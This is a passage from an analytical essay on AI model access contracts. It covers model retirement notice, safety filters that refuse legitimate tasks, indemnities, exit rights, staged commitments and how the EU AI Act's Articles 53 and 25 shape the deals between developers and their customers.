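Buying through a cloud provider can improve other terms. Microsoft has promised Azure customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts or the model's answers, according to the IAPP article. Microsoft also covers paying customers against some copyright claims, as OpenAI does. But the developer's own conditions may still apply. Anthropic (2024) had separate direct agreements with customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and through Google's Vertex. These customers had to follow two companies' rules, and either company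 could change its own.

### When a model retires

When a developer retires a model, the customer bears most of the loss. It has to test the replacement, adjust its prompts, retrain staff and perhaps renew a certification. If each change of model costs the firm in the example $1 million, two retirements during its contract would reduce its expected gain from $7 million to $5 million. The developer's only risk is that the customer will leave instead of moving to the new model.

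OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets the six-month minimum but allows a faster timeline if safety or compliance requires it. Preview models have less protection because OpenAI may change a beta service at any time without notice. In a 2026 email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* (2026), OpenAI told developers that it would shut down a set of older models over the next three to six months. Most of the first batch, scheduled for July 23, were previews. Changes come sooner inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, 2026, about four months after their release, while keeping them available to developers. In 2025 Anthropic's developer documentation promised at least 60 days' notice.

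A customer could argue that OpenAI's notice period is binding, because OpenAI warrants that its services will match its documentation, which includes the notice period. But OpenAI can edit that page of the documentation.

If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, which has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. That is too short to find out whether a replacement model works. Leaving may also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum becomes due immediately unless the customer terminates "for cause". The agreement doesn't specify whether reduced functionality counts as cause, so a firm with a large commitment should settle this before it signs.

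Federal agencies have better terms. If OpenAI discontinues a service they have bought, it refunds the unused part of their fees, and their version of the contract has no clause making the minimum due immediately.

### When a safety filter refuses a needed task

Suppose a developer tightens a filter and the model starts refusing some legitimate requests, which reduces the value of the firm's product from $25 million to $20 million. The firm's gain falls from $7 million to $2 million, but it still stays, and the developer keeps its fee.

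The firm will struggle to recover the 5. Anthropic gives no warranty that its service will be accurate, complete or uninterrupted. OpenAI's warranty covers only what its documentation describes, and OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards would stop some legitimate work. The firm also can't work around the filter, because OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from bypassing safety measures.

A stricter filter might count as an update that materially reduces functionality. But OpenAI decides whether to send the notice that opens the five-day window, and it may regard the filter as an improvement. A customer that depends on a borderline task, such as analysing malicious software, needs written approval for that task before it builds.

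Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated November 13, a customer that disables or ignores a relevant safety feature loses OpenAI's protection against copyright claims over the output.

### When an output harms someone else

If a bank's chatbot gives a saver disastrous advice and the saver sues both the bank and the developer, neither standard contract makes the developer pay the bank's costs, because both developers cover only intellectual property claims. Under OpenAI's agreement, the bank must also defend OpenAI and pay any award against it, since the claim relates to the bank's application. The liability cap doesn't apply to this duty, so a bank that paid OpenAI $100,000 in fees could owe it millions.

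Anthropic's terms are milder. The bank pays Anthropic's costs only if the claim concerns data the bank supplied or use that broke Anthropic's rules, such as skipping the human review that Anthropic's usage policy requires for certain financial advice. If the bank followed every rule and the model was wrong, each side bears its own costs.

The developer normally pays for copyright claims over outputs, but the exceptions are wide. OpenAI won't cover a customer that modified the output, combined it with another company's product or should have known that it infringed someone's rights. It also doesn't cover beta services, so a business that builds on preview access, the earliest step of a staged commitment, has the weakest protection. Customers are also responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

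### What a customer can negotiate, and what it costs

A large customer can ask for an exit right with specific terms. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, a law firm's guide from February 2026, recommends a fixed transition period, help from the old supplier at rates agreed in advance, and continued service until the new system works. Since the customer usually can't take the model with it, the guide suggests a right to export everything around the model: prompts, test sets, logs and records of how the system works. It also suggests asking at the start what the customer would need in order to switch within 90 to 180 days.

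Suppose such terms raise what the firm's product would be worth with another developer from $4 million to $7 million. The firm then loses $3 million instead of $6 million if it has to leave. The highest price the developer can charge after integration also falls, from $21 million to $18 million. With a one-in-five chance of having to leave, the terms are worth about $600,000 to the firm, before counting its better bargaining position. Their cost includes the supplier's hourly charge. The firm must also pay to keep its prompts and tests in a form another model can use, even if it never leaves.

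Longer notice before a model is retired costs the developer money, because it has to keep machines running for a model that few other customers still want. The developer will probably charge for this or refuse. Azure's 18 months show that longer periods are commercially possible, at least for a company with many customers on the same model. A clause promising longer notice needs a safety exception, since no developer should promise to keep a dangerous model running. The customer can ask for the safety reason in writing, and for access to the replacement well before the old model is retired.

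The customer mostly has to build a tested substitute itself. In the earlier example, making the product work with a second developer cost $2 million, and the firm has to pay for testing again whenever either developer changes its model. Keeping an older model from the same developer ready is cheaper. That would have kept a firm running through the Fable shutdown in June, but it would not have helped Windsurf, whose supplier cut off its account. Jan Karstens of Avantra told ITPro that he would rather rely on several suppliers and his own monitoring than on vendors' answers to questionnaires. He sells automation software, so he has a stake in the matter, but a questionnaire does go out of date as soon as a supplier's situation changes.

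Staged volume means promising to buy a little at first and more once the safety terms and test results are satisfactory. In exchange, the customer loses a discount. OpenAI's standard agreement lets the company reduce or remove discounts if a customer lowers its minimum. Suppose a firm would pay $8 million under a full commitment, whether or not it stops early, or $9 million with the right to stop halfway. The flexible contract costs $1 million more if the firm buys the full volume. If the firm stops halfway, it pays $4.5 million instead of $8 million and saves $3.5 million. The flexible contract therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of stopping is above about 22%.

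Small customers can get some of these protections without negotiating. They can pay by use to avoid a minimum spend, buy through a cloud company that keeps models available longer, and store their own copies of prompts and tests. They can't get a higher liability cap or a promise that the usage policy will stay the same.

### The EU AI Act as a set of terms

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI model or system and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The same company can be both.

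Article 53 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They must give documentation to any business that intends to build the model into its own AI system. The documentation must let that business understand what the model can and can't do and meet its own legal duties. At a minimum, it must describe the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. A business can ask for all this before it spends anything on integration.

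OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its signatories commit to answering a customer's request for further information, normally within 14 days.

The Act's minimum list of information for customers doesn't include safety test results. The Commission's AI Office can demand those from the developer, and developers can withhold trade secrets from customers. So a business that suspects a new safety condition is a pretext still can't check, though a regulator could if it chose to.

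Article 25 deals with high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The provider of such a system must document, test and monitor it, which is difficult without help from the company that supplied its model. The Act therefore requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. It leaves the parties to settle the price of that help, liability for losses and the retirement of models.

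### When a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model. This happens if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose, as when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a usage policy may be enough to remove this duty. The employer would then have a provider's obligations but no right to the documents it needs to meet them.

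Fine-tuning a model rarely makes a customer the provider of the model itself. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that trains the model further on its own documents might use 10²⁰, a hundred-thousandth of that. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only its modification. Customers should therefore focus more on what they use a model for than on how much they have trained it.

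### A three-year contract signed in October 2026

Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Article 53 duties for new general-purpose models |
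| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Suppose a recruitment software company signs a three-year contract with a developer on October 1, 2026 and promises to buy $8 million of access a year. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) describes a three-year deal from January 2026 that reportedly includes a revenue commitment. Both contracts would run past December 2027.

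The recruitment company can demand the Article 53 documents when it signs, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't provide them. The company can't yet demand a written agreement under Article 25. The high-risk duties begin 14 months into the contract, when 22 months and $14.7 million of purchases remain.

If the company waits until autumn 2027 to ask for help, the developer will have to sign a written agreement, but it can dispute which information is necessary and charge for assistance. Without the information, the company may be unable to sell a compliant product in Europe and will still owe the $14.7 million, and the developer will know this when it sets its price. OpenAI's standard agreement makes an exception for cancellations "required by law", but this would probably not help, because the Act restricts what the company sells and doesn't cancel its purchase commitment.

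Dealing with the problem in October 2026 would cost less. Morgan Lewis observes that customers usually have the most leverage while negotiating the contract. The company could ask for a contract that lists the information it will need, sets a June 2027 deadline for receiving it, and lets the company cut its minimum if the developer misses the deadline. It could also commit for only 14 months, with an option on the remaining 22. Either choice would probably raise the price per token, for the reasons given above.

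Retiring a model can also end a customer's exemption from the Act's high-risk duties. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the company launches before December 2027, it may avoid the duties for a while. But if the developer retires the model in 2028 on six months' notice, the company has to replace it. In software whose rankings come from the model, that would probably count as a significant change, and the company would have six months to meet obligations it had planned to avoid.

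### Fixing the terms by law or leaving them to contract

The main argument for legal rules is that most customers can't negotiate. A recruitment firm with ten employees has the same right to Article 53 documents as a multinational. Law can also make promises about safety credible, as Laufer and colleagues argued, and protect people who never sign a contract. The indemnities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts move costs between companies, but a rejected job applicant or a badly advised saver has no say in them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Companies can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The Directive covers injury, property damage and data loss,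 so it would not help someone who had only lost money.

The argument for contracts is that customers want different things. A medical device maker may want a model to stay unchanged for years, while a marketing agency wants the newest one every month. A law that set one retirement period for both would be wrong for at least one, and without a safety exception it would force developers to keep running models they had found to be dangerous. Moving liability by law may also have less effect than it seems to, since in Tsoy's model the provider raises its fees to match.

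The law does not settle the terms in advance either. Legislators postponed duties that were due to start in August 2026, so companies that had prepared for that date paid for compliance work more than a year before they needed it, while competitors that had waited kept their money. A contract could have tied the payment to the date the duties took effect. The postponement may still have been sensible, but it shows that legislators, like developers, can change the terms after businesses have invested.

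Legal rules seem most useful for documentation, notice of dangerous faults, and injuries, where the customer can't see the facts or the loss falls on someone outside the contract. The companies are better placed to decide prices, volumes and how much flexibility is worth paying for. Model retirement is harder, because customers value stability differently but small ones can't ask for it. A legal minimum of six months' notice, with an exception for safety, would change little for OpenAI, which already promises that much for most models. It would also stop a developer from shortening the notice period after customers had built on its model.
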